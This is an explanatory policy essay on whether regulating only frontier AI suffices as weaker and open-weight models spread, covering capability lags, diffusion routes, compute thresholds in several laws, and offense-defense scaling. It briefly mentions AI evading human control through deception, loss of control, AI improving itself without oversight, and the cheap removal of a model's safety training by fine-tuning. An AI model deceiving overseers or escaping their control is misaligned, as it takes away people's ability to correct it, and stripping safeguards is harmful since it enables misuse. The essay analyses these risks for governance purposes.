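# Whether controlling only the most advanced AI is enough when weaker AI keeps spreading

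## What does it mean to control only the frontier?

Frontier-only control is a policy that restricts the most capable AI models and leaves weaker ones largely alone. The frontier is the highest capability that any developer has reached at a given time, and only a few companies work there. Everyone else is a trailing actor, such as a second-tier lab that trains its own models, a business that adapts a model someone else published, or a lone user with a downloaded copy.

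Supporters of controlling only the frontier hold that the worst harms require the most advanced models. They can tolerate a weaker model spreading a year or two later because, by then, frontier models and the defences built with them will have improved. Critics answer that a dangerous capability remains dangerous after more advanced models appear. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen when it was new can still do so two years later, when far more people have it.

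*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives two reasons for starting with frontier AI. Surprises, both good and bad, are likely to appear there first, and so few firms build frontier systems that a government can follow their work without a large new bureaucracy. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) are more careful in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They argue that if the most severe risks come from the most capable models and their large-scale use, overseeing the biggest developers can address those risks "at least for a time".

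In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy analyst Helen Toner separates "frontier targets" from "fixed-capability targets". A frontier target, such as knowing how fast AI is advancing, can be met by watching the few largest systems. A fixed-capability target concerns a particular level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the power grid, and that ability "will rapidly become cheaper and more widely available" once a developer has reached it.

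### What counts as a catastrophe

In this dispute, "catastrophe" means mass casualties, crippled infrastructure, or an AI system that people cannot stop. Toner describes mass casualties as thousands or millions of deaths, perhaps more. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, gives the standard definitions for the other two. Critical infrastructure is the organisations, facilities and systems on which a society depends, such as food, energy and transport. Loss of control means that one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The term "catastrophe" here excludes fraud and fake images, though they do real damage.

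The answer depends on how broadly "dangerous" is defined. Toner's argument about fixed levels concerns misuse by people, and Toner explicitly treats loss of control separately. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) uses a much broader definition. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it can do catastrophic harm directly, if it can substantially help to develop another model that can, or if someone could modify it to do either. By that definition, a model too weak to attack anything may still count because it speeds up AI research. A broader definition includes models further below the frontier, so a frontier-only policy covers less of the danger.

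### Training, running and publishing a model

An AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the model does well on its training data. Running the trained model, called inference, means using the weights to compute an output from an input. Training and inference both require compute, a term for computing operations and also for the chips that perform them. The capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute depends on algorithmic efficiency, which rises as researchers find better methods.

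Training a leading AI model takes far more hardware than running one. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, with tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Barnett notes that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a cluster of only a few. A government that wants to control training can therefore focus on a small number of very large sites, but to control how people use an existing model, it may have to monitor anyone who owns a few good chips. Scale still matters after training, because a company with a huge data centre can run far more copies than a hobbyist can, and run them faster.

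A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private, so outsiders can use it only through an interface that the developer controls. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify it. People often call open-weight models open source, but this is usually wrong because most of their developers withhold the training code and data, and some attach restrictive licences.

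Much of the current worry is about AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, with little or no human supervision. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, has a simulated cyberattack exercise for agents. In the exercise, described in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the agent starts with a foothold in a corporate network of about 20 machines and must complete a chain of 32 steps to finish the attack. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. A capable agent can carry out an attack as well as explain it, so its user needs much less skill than someone who only has a chatbot's explanation.

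### Three ways of being behind

A trailing actor can be "behind" the frontier in three senses. The capability gap is the difference in capability between the frontier and the trailing actor at one moment, measured in points on some scale. The lag is how long ago the frontier was at the trailing actor's current level. Catch-up time is how long the trailing actor would need to reach the present frontier if the frontier stopped advancing.

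The time by which a laboratory trails the frontier can be quite different from the time it would need to catch up if the frontier stopped. Suppose, as an invented example, that the best model in the world scores 100 on some test of general ability and a trailing laboratory's best model scores 94. The frontier has been rising by 1 point a month, so the laboratory is six months behind. If the frontier stopped, the laboratory would soon have less to learn from others and would gain only half a point a month, taking 12 months to catch up. Two years later, the frontier is at 140 and rising by 2 points a month, while the laboratory is at 128, still six months behind. But the laboratory has bought a great many chips and could now gain 1.5 points a month if the frontier stopped, so it would catch up in 8 months.

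| | At the start | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier score | 100 | 140 |
| Trailing laboratory's score | 94 | 128 |
| Capability gap | 6 points | 12 points |
| Lag | 6 months | 6 months |
| Catch-up time | 12 months | 8 months |

The laboratory is falling behind if we measure the gap, which has doubled. It is holding its place if we measure the lag, which has not changed, and closing in if we measure the catch-up time, which has fallen by a third.

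Which measure matters most depends on the concern. If the concern is a fixed level of capability, the lag is the most useful, since it gives a rough idea of how long after the frontier everyone else will reach that level, provided the trailing actors keep pace. Toner calls this interval an adaptation buffer when society uses it to prepare. The gap matters more when attackers with weaker models face defenders with stronger ones. Catch-up time matters most under a frontier cap, a rule that no one may train a model beyond a set level.

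The economist Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) explains why catch-up time can exceed the lag. In a simple version of Gan's model, the follower advances through its own research, at a speed *a*, and by picking up the leader's discoveries, which closes a fixed share *d* of the remaining gap *G* each month. A follower that keeps pace with a moving leader gains *a* + *dG* per month, so its lag is *G*/(*a* + *dG*). Once the leader halts, the follower has less left to pick up as the gap shrinks, until only its own research moves it forward. Catching up then takes ln(1 + *dG*/*a*)/*d* months, which is always longer than the lag. Gan's main example pairs a lag of six months with a catch-up time of 12, which implies that the follower initially gets about four fifths of its progress from the leader. These figures describe a scenario, and Gan does not offer them as estimates for any real country.

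In the same model, a longer lag can go together with a shorter warning. If leader and follower both stop advancing while their stock of chips keeps growing, the gap between them stays fixed. But the time the follower would need to catch up if it secretly started again falls from 12 months to 8.61 after a year and 5.74 after two. Meanwhile, the lag grows from six months to 18 and then 30, only because time passes.

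Analysts measure both the gap and the lag. The research group Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been, on average, four months and 8 index points behind the closed frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put one Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on 3 December. These figures compare only released models, but the frontier as defined above also includes unreleased ones, so the true lag may be longer. There is no comparable measurement of catch-up time, because the frontier has never stopped advancing.

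### How a capability spreads

Diffusion is the spread of a capability from those who first had it to others. It has four routes.

A developer can publish the weights. Everyone who downloads them then has the whole capability without having trained anything.

Another developer can replicate the capability by training its own model to the same level, without the first developer's cooperation. Leaks and employees who change companies make this easier, and it gets cheaper as chips and methods improve.

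Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Because it needs only outputs, it also works on closed models. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who fine-tuned a highly capable model using as few as 1,000 examples from leading models. Distillation does not by itself push the frontier forward, because it needs a stronger teacher.

Finally, an intruder or an insider can steal the weights of a closed model. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

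Paying for access to a closed model belongs in a different category. The customer can use the model, and sometimes fine-tune it, but the developer can watch for abuse, refuse requests and close the account.

How long a trailing actor takes to catch up depends on the route. Replicating or distilling a frontier model takes time, but an actor who steals the best model, or downloads it after its developer publishes it, reaches the frontier immediately. The lags that analysts measure therefore reflect how developers and thieves have behaved so far. Companies have mostly kept their strongest models closed, and nobody is publicly known to have stolen one. A policy that relies on a delay of a year or two also relies on both of these conditions continuing.

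### Why nobody can recall published weights

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) observes that a developer who discovers a hazard in a closed model can patch the model or pull it from distribution. Once the weights are published, the developer can no longer do either. According to AISI, the developer also loses the ability to detect and disrupt misuse, to strengthen safeguards as users find holes in them, and to decide who has access. AISI's later *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says of a model already released that it "cannot be recalled".

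The main reason is that weights are an ordinary computer file. By Barnett's figures, the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a drive that anyone can buy. Websites that host models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can take one down, and Bengio and colleagues regard this as a significant barrier to casual misusers. A determined person can still find the file on another site or get it from someone who saved a copy. The developer can publish a corrected version, but it cannot repair the copies already in circulation or make anyone install the new one.

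Safeguards built into the model are not durable either. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but that training works by changing the model's weights, so anyone who has the weights can undo it with further training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, with less than $200 of compute.

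Barnett thinks a government is very unlikely to be able to undo a release that the developer cannot, and rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model "almost impossible" to reverse. If only a limited group had received the weights, the authorities might step in, but they would struggle to establish that no one had made further copies. Even before release, a state that deleted a dangerous model would have no reliable way to prove it to a rival, because ordinary training spreads copies of the weights over many chips and saves many intermediate versions.

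Publishing a model's weights can still be worthwhile. Open weights let people keep sensitive data on their own machines, adapt a model to a neglected language, and do safety research that a closed interface does not permit. Bengio and colleagues say that for models too weak to be dangerous, these benefits may outweigh the added risk. But a release cannot be undone, which makes misjudging the risk more serious, and the risk is harder to judge than it looks because a model's abilities can change after release. Toner, who is sceptical of strict limits on access, raises the possibility that new techniques will suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. A developer deciding whether to publish therefore has to estimate both what the model can do now and what others may get it to do later.

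## Which plans assume that catastrophe needs frontier capability?

Frontier-only control spares most developers that estimate. Below some line, nobody has to show a regulator what a model can do or what others might get it to do, because the people who drew the line expect weaker models to fall short of catastrophe. They rarely spell the reasoning out. In steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. To cause a catastrophe, a person, group or AI system needs capability at or near the frontier.
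2. Trailing actors reach any given level of capability only after a lag.
3. The lag is long enough for society to prepare for that level.
4. So controlling the frontier is enough.

"Near the frontier" is ambiguous. It may mean close to the best models at the time of the attack, so an attacker in 2030 would need something close to the best model of 2030. In that case, an actor who stays well behind never becomes dangerous. It may also mean close to today's frontier, a fixed level that only a few companies have reached so far. Everyone else will probably reach that level eventually, so the argument would depend on what society does before then.

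The argument also depends on two assumptions that the steps leave out. The first, already mentioned, is that the best weights are neither published nor stolen. The second is that preparation can reduce the harm the capability could do. Two years is useful for patching software, but much less useful against a pathogen if nobody has a vaccine by then.

Step 1 depends on whether danger comes from an absolute level of capability or from a lead over defenders. The history of first-generation nuclear weapons is relevant here, as is the evidence on whether open-weight models have already crossed dangerous thresholds. To judge step 2, we need to know why capabilities get cheaper and how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. We can check step 3 against what happened when people could download models with hacking abilities once limited to the frontier, and against what defenders can get done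 within the lag. Even if all three steps hold today, the conclusion could fail later, because a policy that slows the frontier may also shorten the lag. We therefore also need to know whether a frontier cap would hold back trailing actors too, and what else governments would have to control.

### Two meanings of "frontier AI"

Much of the vocabulary comes from a 2023 white paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, whose contributors included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *Frontier AI Regulation* mainly defines frontier AI by danger, as foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have "dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Examples of these capabilities include letting a non-expert design and make a new biological weapon, and evading human control through deception. Some contributors prefer an alternative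 definition based on novelty, in which frontier AI is development that aims at new and broad capabilities. A regulator might apply this definition to any model trained with more compute than the models already in use.

In 2023 the choice made little practical difference. Anderljung and colleagues thought no existing foundation model was dangerous enough to qualify, so the first to qualify would almost certainly be a new model.

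The two definitions cover different models once an old level of capability takes less compute to reach. Suppose a company uses 10^26 operations to train the first model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen. Both definitions cover it. Four years later, better methods let a small firm reach the same level with a tenth of the compute, while the frontier has moved far ahead. The small firm's model is as dangerous as the original but no longer novel. After another four years, a university group can train one too. A regulator using the danger definition now has many developers to supervise, and the number is growing, while a regulator using the novelty definition still has only a few and doesn't cover any of these later models.

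This can take less than eight years. Anderljung and colleagues report that other developers commonly reproduced or improved on newly announced results within one to two years. Seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had developed Gopher, which beat GPT-3 on a wide range of tests.

They expected the danger and novelty definitions to diverge. They write that as regulators learn which capabilities are dangerous, it will become possible to identify training runs likely to produce those capabilities "despite not achieving state-of-the-art performance". So they meant the danger definition to include models below the frontier. A model may also stop meeting that definition once society's defences improve. The danger definition therefore requires someone to check whether society has prepared before a model is released from control, while the novelty definition assumes that it has.

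The advantage of the novelty definition is convenience. A developer needs to know before training whether the rules apply, and nobody can reliably predict which dangerous abilities a planned model will have.

A small change in wording can change whether a policy covers a fixed level of capability or only the moving frontier. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses a British government definition that covers general-purpose models matching or exceeding "the most advanced models". An earlier version had "today's most advanced models", which one could read as fixing the level at that of 2023, so that an equally capable model built in 2030 would still be covered. Without "today's", the level rises with the frontier, and the 2030 model is no longer covered.

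Some plans define the most dangerous systems both by how close they are to the frontier and by what they can do. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes three tiers of access, with frontier systems in the top one and no public download of their weights. Regulators would leave the weakest systems open, on the grounds that even a copy without safeguards can do only limited harm. The top tier is for systems "at or near the frontier", yet regulators would decide which systems belong there mainly by testing for dangerous capabilities. A five-year-old model that can help make a pathogen would meet the test for the top tier without fitting its description. I expect regulators would follow the test, since the plan puts a system in the highest tier that any criterion indicates. The top tier would then keep filling up with models that are nowhere near the frontier.

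### Whom the laws cover

Legislators have mostly avoided the question by using training compute to decide which models to regulate. Compute is easy to measure, and developers can estimate it before training starts. Koessler and colleagues call it a "very imperfect proxy for risk" and recommend it only as a first filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny. The laws differ in how much they add to that filter.

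The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has the widest reach. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and it places stricter duties on the provider. These duties cover a trailing developer that offers a dangerous model above that threshold in the EU, even if it publishes the weights. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. But the Act ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or to a comparable impact. A dangerous model well behind the frontier might not qualify, depending on how the Commission interprets "impact".

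California's SB 53, signed in 2025, sets a compute threshold ten times higher than the EU's. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. Anyone who trains one has some duties, such as reporting critical safety incidents, and a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by absolute amounts of harm, including a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. But these duties apply only to developers that have trained a model above the compute threshold. A laboratory that builds a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, and has never trained a larger one, has none, although the EU would presume that the model poses systemic risk.

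New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, combines the 10^26 compute threshold with the $500 million revenue threshold, so a company with a dangerous model escapes if it falls below either one. Illinois's SB 315 likewise reserves its main duties, including yearly independent audits from 2028, for large frontier developers. Neither law is designed to cover a trailing developer whose model is dangerous but cheap to train.

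California's threshold of 10^26 operations may already be too high to cover some frontier models. In *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) pointed to Anthropic's statement that its frontier models mostly took no more than 10^26 operations, and often considerably fewer. Another user replied that the statement concerned most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the strongest may have used more. Even so, a laboratory that learned the same methods could apparently match some recent frontier models without crossing that threshold. backslashN saw this as a problem for international agreements that depend on verifying compute, including the AI Futures Project's Plan A.

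Anderljung and colleagues had suggested 10^26 operations as one possible threshold and warned that it would become less effective as algorithms grew more efficient. They proposed a formula, tied to standard tests, that could lower the threshold over time, much as American law adjusts sums of money for inflation. They also noticed that a developer can publish a model trained just below the threshold, and someone else can then train it further until it exceeds the threshold. To close this loophole, regulators could set some minimal requirements for publishing models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold. Both changes aim the rule at dangerous models but make it less simple, since a falling threshold covers smaller developers every year.

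### The White House exclusion

The federal government, by contrast, has left out open models. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets frontier developers voluntarily submit new models for review by federal cybersecurity agencies, as Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reported. The administration then wrote a framework for these reviews but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not restrict open models after release, and it also seems likely to leave out companies with less advanced systems.

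Outsiders cannot check where the framework's capability threshold lies because it is classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials will share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". But it is clear enough that a trailing developer's dangerous open-weight model falls outside the framework on two separate grounds, its open weights and its position behind the frontier.

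There is a case for this. The strongest models are closed, so reviewers who see those first will usually learn of a new danger before an open model has it. A voluntary American scheme would also have little influence over Chinese laboratories, which publish many of the best open models. But the result is odd, because officials get 30 days to examine a closed model, which its developer could patch or withdraw later, and no time to examine an open one, which nobody can recall. "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk," objects Henry Papadatos of the safety nonprofit SaferAI, quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

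### Aguirre's cap and what lies beneath it

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, wants much stricter limits on the most advanced AI. He would prohibit AI that is highly capable, general and autonomous at once, along with the superintelligence that might follow from it. He would allow AI with only one or two of those properties, as a tool under human control. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*, gives a small language model and the Go-playing system AlphaGo as examples of the least problematic kind.

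Because those properties are hard to define in law, Aguirre backs up the prohibition with two compute caps. The first would limit training to 10^27 operations in total, which was more than anyone had used when Aguirre wrote in early 2025. The second would limit running a model to 10^20 operations per second. A distilled model's training total would include the compute used to train the larger model it learned from, so developers could not use distillation to get under the cap. The United States would impose the caps first, then negotiate an agreement with China and other countries. An international agency would oversee the agreement, and safeguards built into chips would help enforce it.

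Aguirre's plan also regulates models below the cap, so it is not purely frontier-only control. Developers would have to register training runs above 10^25 operations. A developer whose model combined all three properties would be liable for any harm the model caused, even if the developer was not at fault, unless the model qualified for an exemption. Models strong in two of the properties would need a safety case, a reasoned argument that the risk of major harm is low enough, before deployment. Open-weight models would get no exemption from the safety rules, and regulators would assume that users will remove any safeguard they can.

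Aguirre's reason is misuse. Someone who wanted a new chemical weapon today would have to find and persuade a team of chemists, but a capable tool could replace that team. Keep The Future Human argues that if anyone could download and modify such a tool, governments would need "strong restrictions as to what can be publicly released", comparable to those on details of nuclear weapons and explosives. The cap is meant to prevent superintelligence and loss of control. Step 1 is fairly plausible for that purpose, since only the largest projects could reach superintelligence first, but Aguirre does not rely on it for weapons. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute goes further and would restrict research as well as training.

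Keep The Future Human calls tool systems below the cap "probably manageable" as long as they stay comparable to "today's most cutting-edge systems", but adds that society could also fail to manage them. "Today" was early 2025, and the frontier has since moved well past that level. The larger problem is that this judgement is about capability, while the cap limits compute. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 every year. If general models improved at that rate, a system that initially needed the full 10^27 operations allowed by the cap would need a tenth of that after about two and a half years. Aguirre accepts that a fixed cap would soon stop being useful, and would let the international agency lower it.

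### Plans to slow the frontier

The newest proposals from the companies concern how fast frontier AI advances. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five of them, including testing and auditing, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

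One version of pacing would use pretraining loss, which measures how well a model has learned to compress text before its later training. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed that laboratories adopt common limits on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, giving the company's own figures and some reservations. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns skills such as writing code and solving science problems.

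A loss limit is a fixed level, so in principle a laboratory two years behind would eventually reach it too. In practice it would bind only those who had adopted it. Starting with the leaders makes sense for the danger that worries Kaplan most here, AI improving itself without human oversight. Misuse is different, and Anthropic's position on open models reflects that. In July 2026 Anthropic denied ever having called for a ban on them and wrote that open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities are a public good", a condition based on danger, regardless of how new a model is.

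### Why start at the frontier at all?

There are good reasons for the design, and some of them survive even if step 1 is false.

The most practical reason to focus on frontier AI is that there are few firms to watch. Anderljung and colleagues estimate that the compute for a training run of 10^26 operations would cost around $100 million or more at 2023 prices. Anyone who can pay that can also pay for safety tests. Koessler and colleagues add that much of the risk could come from a small number of decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. An inspector could therefore learn a lot by being present for only those decisions.

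Anderljung and colleagues also help explain why surprises tend to appear at the frontier first. Particular abilities can emerge suddenly as models grow, and testers cannot check for every one. Users have kept finding new abilities after release, for instance that a model solves more problems when asked to reason step by step. Evaluators therefore have the most to learn from the first model at a new level. I find this the strongest argument for watching the frontier because it does not assume that weaker models are harmless. If a fixed level of capability is dangerous, early warning is worth even more. But a warning only helps if someone acts on it, and the frontier rules themselves will not stop the capability from spreading.

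Anderljung and colleagues also want to limit the burden of regulation by clearly exempting small and academic developers, "whose models will likely contribute very little to overall risk". This was reasonable when they wrote it, but it repeats step 1 as a prediction about what small developers can build, and that prediction gets less certain as the cost of a given capability falls. But supervising everyone with a capable model would have to be far more intrusive, and Anderljung and colleagues already worry that governments could abuse their power over a handful of companies.

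Several of the design's supporters treat it as temporary, including Pilz, Heim and Brown, whose caveat about time is discussed above. Anderljung and colleagues list the high cost of training among their proposal's assumptions. They suggest that if millions of people could build frontier models, governments might have to do more to regulate how people use AI and to protect society from dangerous uses they could no longer prevent.

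## Does danger depend on an absolute level or on a lead over defenders?

The case for controlling only the most advanced AI starts from the claim that causing a catastrophe requires AI at or near the frontier. Whether it does depends on what an attacker has to overcome.

Let *A* be the attacker's capability. On the absolute view, harm becomes possible once *A* reaches a fixed threshold *T*, whatever capability anyone else has. On the relative view, harm becomes possible only when *A* exceeds *D*, the capability that defenders have deployed. For example, *D* does not include a security tool that a laboratory has built but no hospital has installed.

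Controlling only frontier AI can therefore only postpone the harm if danger depends on an absolute level of capability, but it may be enough if danger depends on a lead over defenders, because *D* rises along with *A*.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the frontier is at 100 and gains 20 points a year. The trailing actor is one year behind, at 80, and the absolute threshold for danger is 90.

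| | Now | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 100 | 110 | 120 | 140 |
| Trailing actor (*A*) | 80 | 90 | 100 | 120 |
| Defenders who deploy at once (*D*) | 100 | 110 | 120 | 140 |
| Defenders who take 18 months (*D*) | 70 | 80 | 90 | 110 |

The trailing actor reaches the threshold after six months, although the gap of 20 points never changes. On the absolute view, the danger begins then, and no later advance at the frontier removes it. On the relative view, the outcome depends on how quickly defenders deploy frontier tools. If they deploy them at once, they stay 20 points ahead of the attacker. If deployment takes 18 months, their tools are always 30 points below the current frontier and 10 points below the attacker's.

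More generally, suppose the frontier gains *g* points a year, the trailing actor lags by *L* years, and defenders take *d* years to deploy what the frontier offers. The defenders' lead is then

*D* − *A* = *g*(*L* − *d*),

which is positive only if *d* is shorter than *L*. Anyone who relies on the relative view therefore has to show that defenders deploy new tools faster than attackers catch up. Faster progress does not help by itself. If the frontier gained 40 points a year and both delays stayed the same, the prompt defenders would lead by 40 points instead of 20, but the slow ones would trail by 20 instead of 10.

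Both conditions can apply at once, since an attacker must be capable of the attack and also get past the defences. The slow defenders in the example are behind from the first day, but they are unharmed for six months because the attacker is still below the threshold. The dispute is then about which condition is harder for the attacker to meet.

*What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, by Heim and Pilz, describes a scenario in which a leading developer has already reached a more dangerous capability Y by the time a smaller company reaches dangerous capability X. This lead protects people from X only if something at the level of Y is useful against X.

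### Defenders who stand still

If *D* stops rising, the relative view becomes the same as the absolute view. An organisation whose defences stay at 90 for years is in the same position as one that faces a fixed threshold of 90.

Many organisations are close to that position. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, contrast companies such as Google, which spend heavily on security, with "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software and install updates late. They cite British government figures showing that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. The WannaCry attack of 2017 hit hundreds of thousands of computers two months after Microsoft released the fix. So *D* varies widely between organisations, and the same attacker can be behind one and far ahead of another.

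Controls on the frontier can hold *D* down. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that countries can secure their critical systems without owning frontier models, but need assured access to sufficient capability. In June 2026, users outside the United States lost access to the most capable models. The paper treats this as an early test of whether the countries that produce AI understand that their controls now shape their allies' cyber defence. In the example's terms, a restriction meant to slow attackers can also lengthen *d* for defenders.

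### What happens as both sides improve

Comparing *A* with *D* directly assumes that a point of attack is worth a point of defence, which it rarely is. An old military rule of thumb is that an army needs about three times the defenders' strength at the place where it attacks. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) instead divides the insecurity added by one more unit of attackers' AI by the insecurity removed by one more unit of defenders' AI. In its model, attackers' AI also makes defenders' AI less effective, but only once defenders have deployed some.

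Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. They write the attacker's expected success as a function *F*(*A*, *D*), where *A* and *D* now stand for each side's investment, and increase both in a fixed ratio. Better AI has much the same effect as extra investment, because each side finds more with the same effort.

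One of their two main examples concerns zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose a system has *N* flaws, each side finds some of them at random, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker can then expect this many usable flaws:

min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

Suppose a system has ten flaws, and an attacker can use only those the defender hasn't found and fixed. If each side finds two, the attacker has 1.6 usable flaws on average. If each finds five, the attacker has 2.5. The average falls back to 1.6 when each finds eight, and to zero when each finds all ten. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern, in which growing investment benefits attackers first and defenders later, offensive-then-defensive scaling.

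In this model, danger depends on both the absolute level and the lead. If the defender finds five of the ten flaws and the attacker finds only four, the attacker can still expect two that work. A defender who finds all ten is safe from any attacker, however advanced. Danger is greatest at middle levels, rather than always rising with the level as the absolute view would suggest.

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce this pattern:

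- Full coverage of any one point stops an attack there.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- At lower levels of investment, the attacker can find points with thin coverage.
- The attack as a whole succeeds to some degree if it gets through somewhere, and fails if it gets through nowhere.

Missile defence probably does not meet the condition about covering every point, because a ship cannot surround itself with a wall of interceptors that never interfere with one another. Suppose each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping a missile, and every missile that gets past hits the ship. Ten missiles against ten interceptors produce two hits on average, and 100 against 100 produce 20, so the ship is much worse off even though the ratio of missiles to interceptors is the same.

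### Hacking, where defenders can fix the flaw

The view that danger depends on a lead over defenders fits hacking best, because a defender can fix a flaw once and send the fix to everyone who uses the software. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defenders would have a decisive advantage if they could find most of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appear. Automation may also help defenders because, if both sides use similar tools, they may tend to find the same flaws, which defenders can then fix.

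Leading developers also have more chips. Pilz and colleagues point out that even if capability reached a ceiling and attackers caught up, the leaders could still run many more copies of their models for defence. The leaders' capability advantage is largest over individuals and smallest over authoritarian states or well-funded companies that can train models near the frontier themselves.

All of this assumes that defenders act on what they find. Murphy and Stone object that many do not, and one oversight can be enough to let attackers in. In 2017 the credit-reporting company Equifax patched its systems within days of a warning but missed one old web application, and attackers used that application to take records on about 148 million Americans.

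Companies with weak security have often escaped attack because skilled attackers were scarce and had more profitable targets. Murphy and Stone expect AI to remove this protection by making attacks cheaper and less dependent on expertise. The resulting danger depends on something like an absolute threshold of capability. Once anyone can download a model that runs routine attacks unaided, poorly secured systems become worth attacking, and a stronger model does not protect an organisation that has not deployed it.

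Whether the result is a catastrophe or just many costly break-ins depends partly on whether the organisations that run the power grid and the water supply can afford adequate security. Murphy and Stone cite a warning that small organisations with too little money for security often include providers of critical infrastructure.

Speed also matters after a break-in. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) compares a defender who can invest only in finding flaws with one who can also invest in faster repair. When attacks are very cheap, the best plan puts all the extra investment into repair. This cuts the expected time the system stays compromised from 0.79 to 0.30 in the model's units and lowers the defender's total cost by more than a third. Faster repair limits the damage even when attacking is still worthwhile, so an attacker who is ahead of the defenders does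 not necessarily do catastrophic harm.

### Biology, where attack may be far easier

In biology, a lead may protect defenders much less. If defenders needed two points of capability to offset each point of an attacker's, the trailing actor at 80 would overwhelm them even if they had fully deployed the frontier capability of 100, because they would need 160. Pilz and colleagues suggest that even a very capable protein model might not easily find cures for toxic agents that a somewhat weaker model had helped to develop.

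Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work, but their conditions suggest why defence may be difficult. Covering every point would mean protecting everyone against every agent an attacker might choose. A vaccine usually protects against one disease or a few related ones, and unlike a software fix, it has to be manufactured and delivered dose by dose. Defences that work against many pathogens, such as cleaner indoor air, would come closer to full coverage.

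The dangerous level may also lie well below the frontier. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures, took about 10^20 operations to train. That is roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year, and a hundred-thousandth of the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. They worry that similar specialised design tools could help someone develop a biological weapon. If they could, rules that cover only the largest general-purpose models would miss that danger.

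When defence is this hard, a government may have to limit who gets the capability. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, set out when that is justified. They divide misuse into stages: someone acquires a capability and misuses it, the misuse causes harm, and society responds. They generally prefer to act at the later stages, because harmful uses are then easier to tell from good ones. But they think restricting the capability is warranted when later measures are not enough, the potential harm is large, and the restriction can target misuse without preventing too many good uses.

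Even rare misuse can justify a restriction. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one use in 10,000 is harmful but does 100,000 times as much harm as an ordinary use does good. The harm then outweighs the benefit by about ten to one. Anderljung and Hazell would still ask how well the restriction separates harmful uses from ordinary ones, since a poorly targeted one could do more harm than good.

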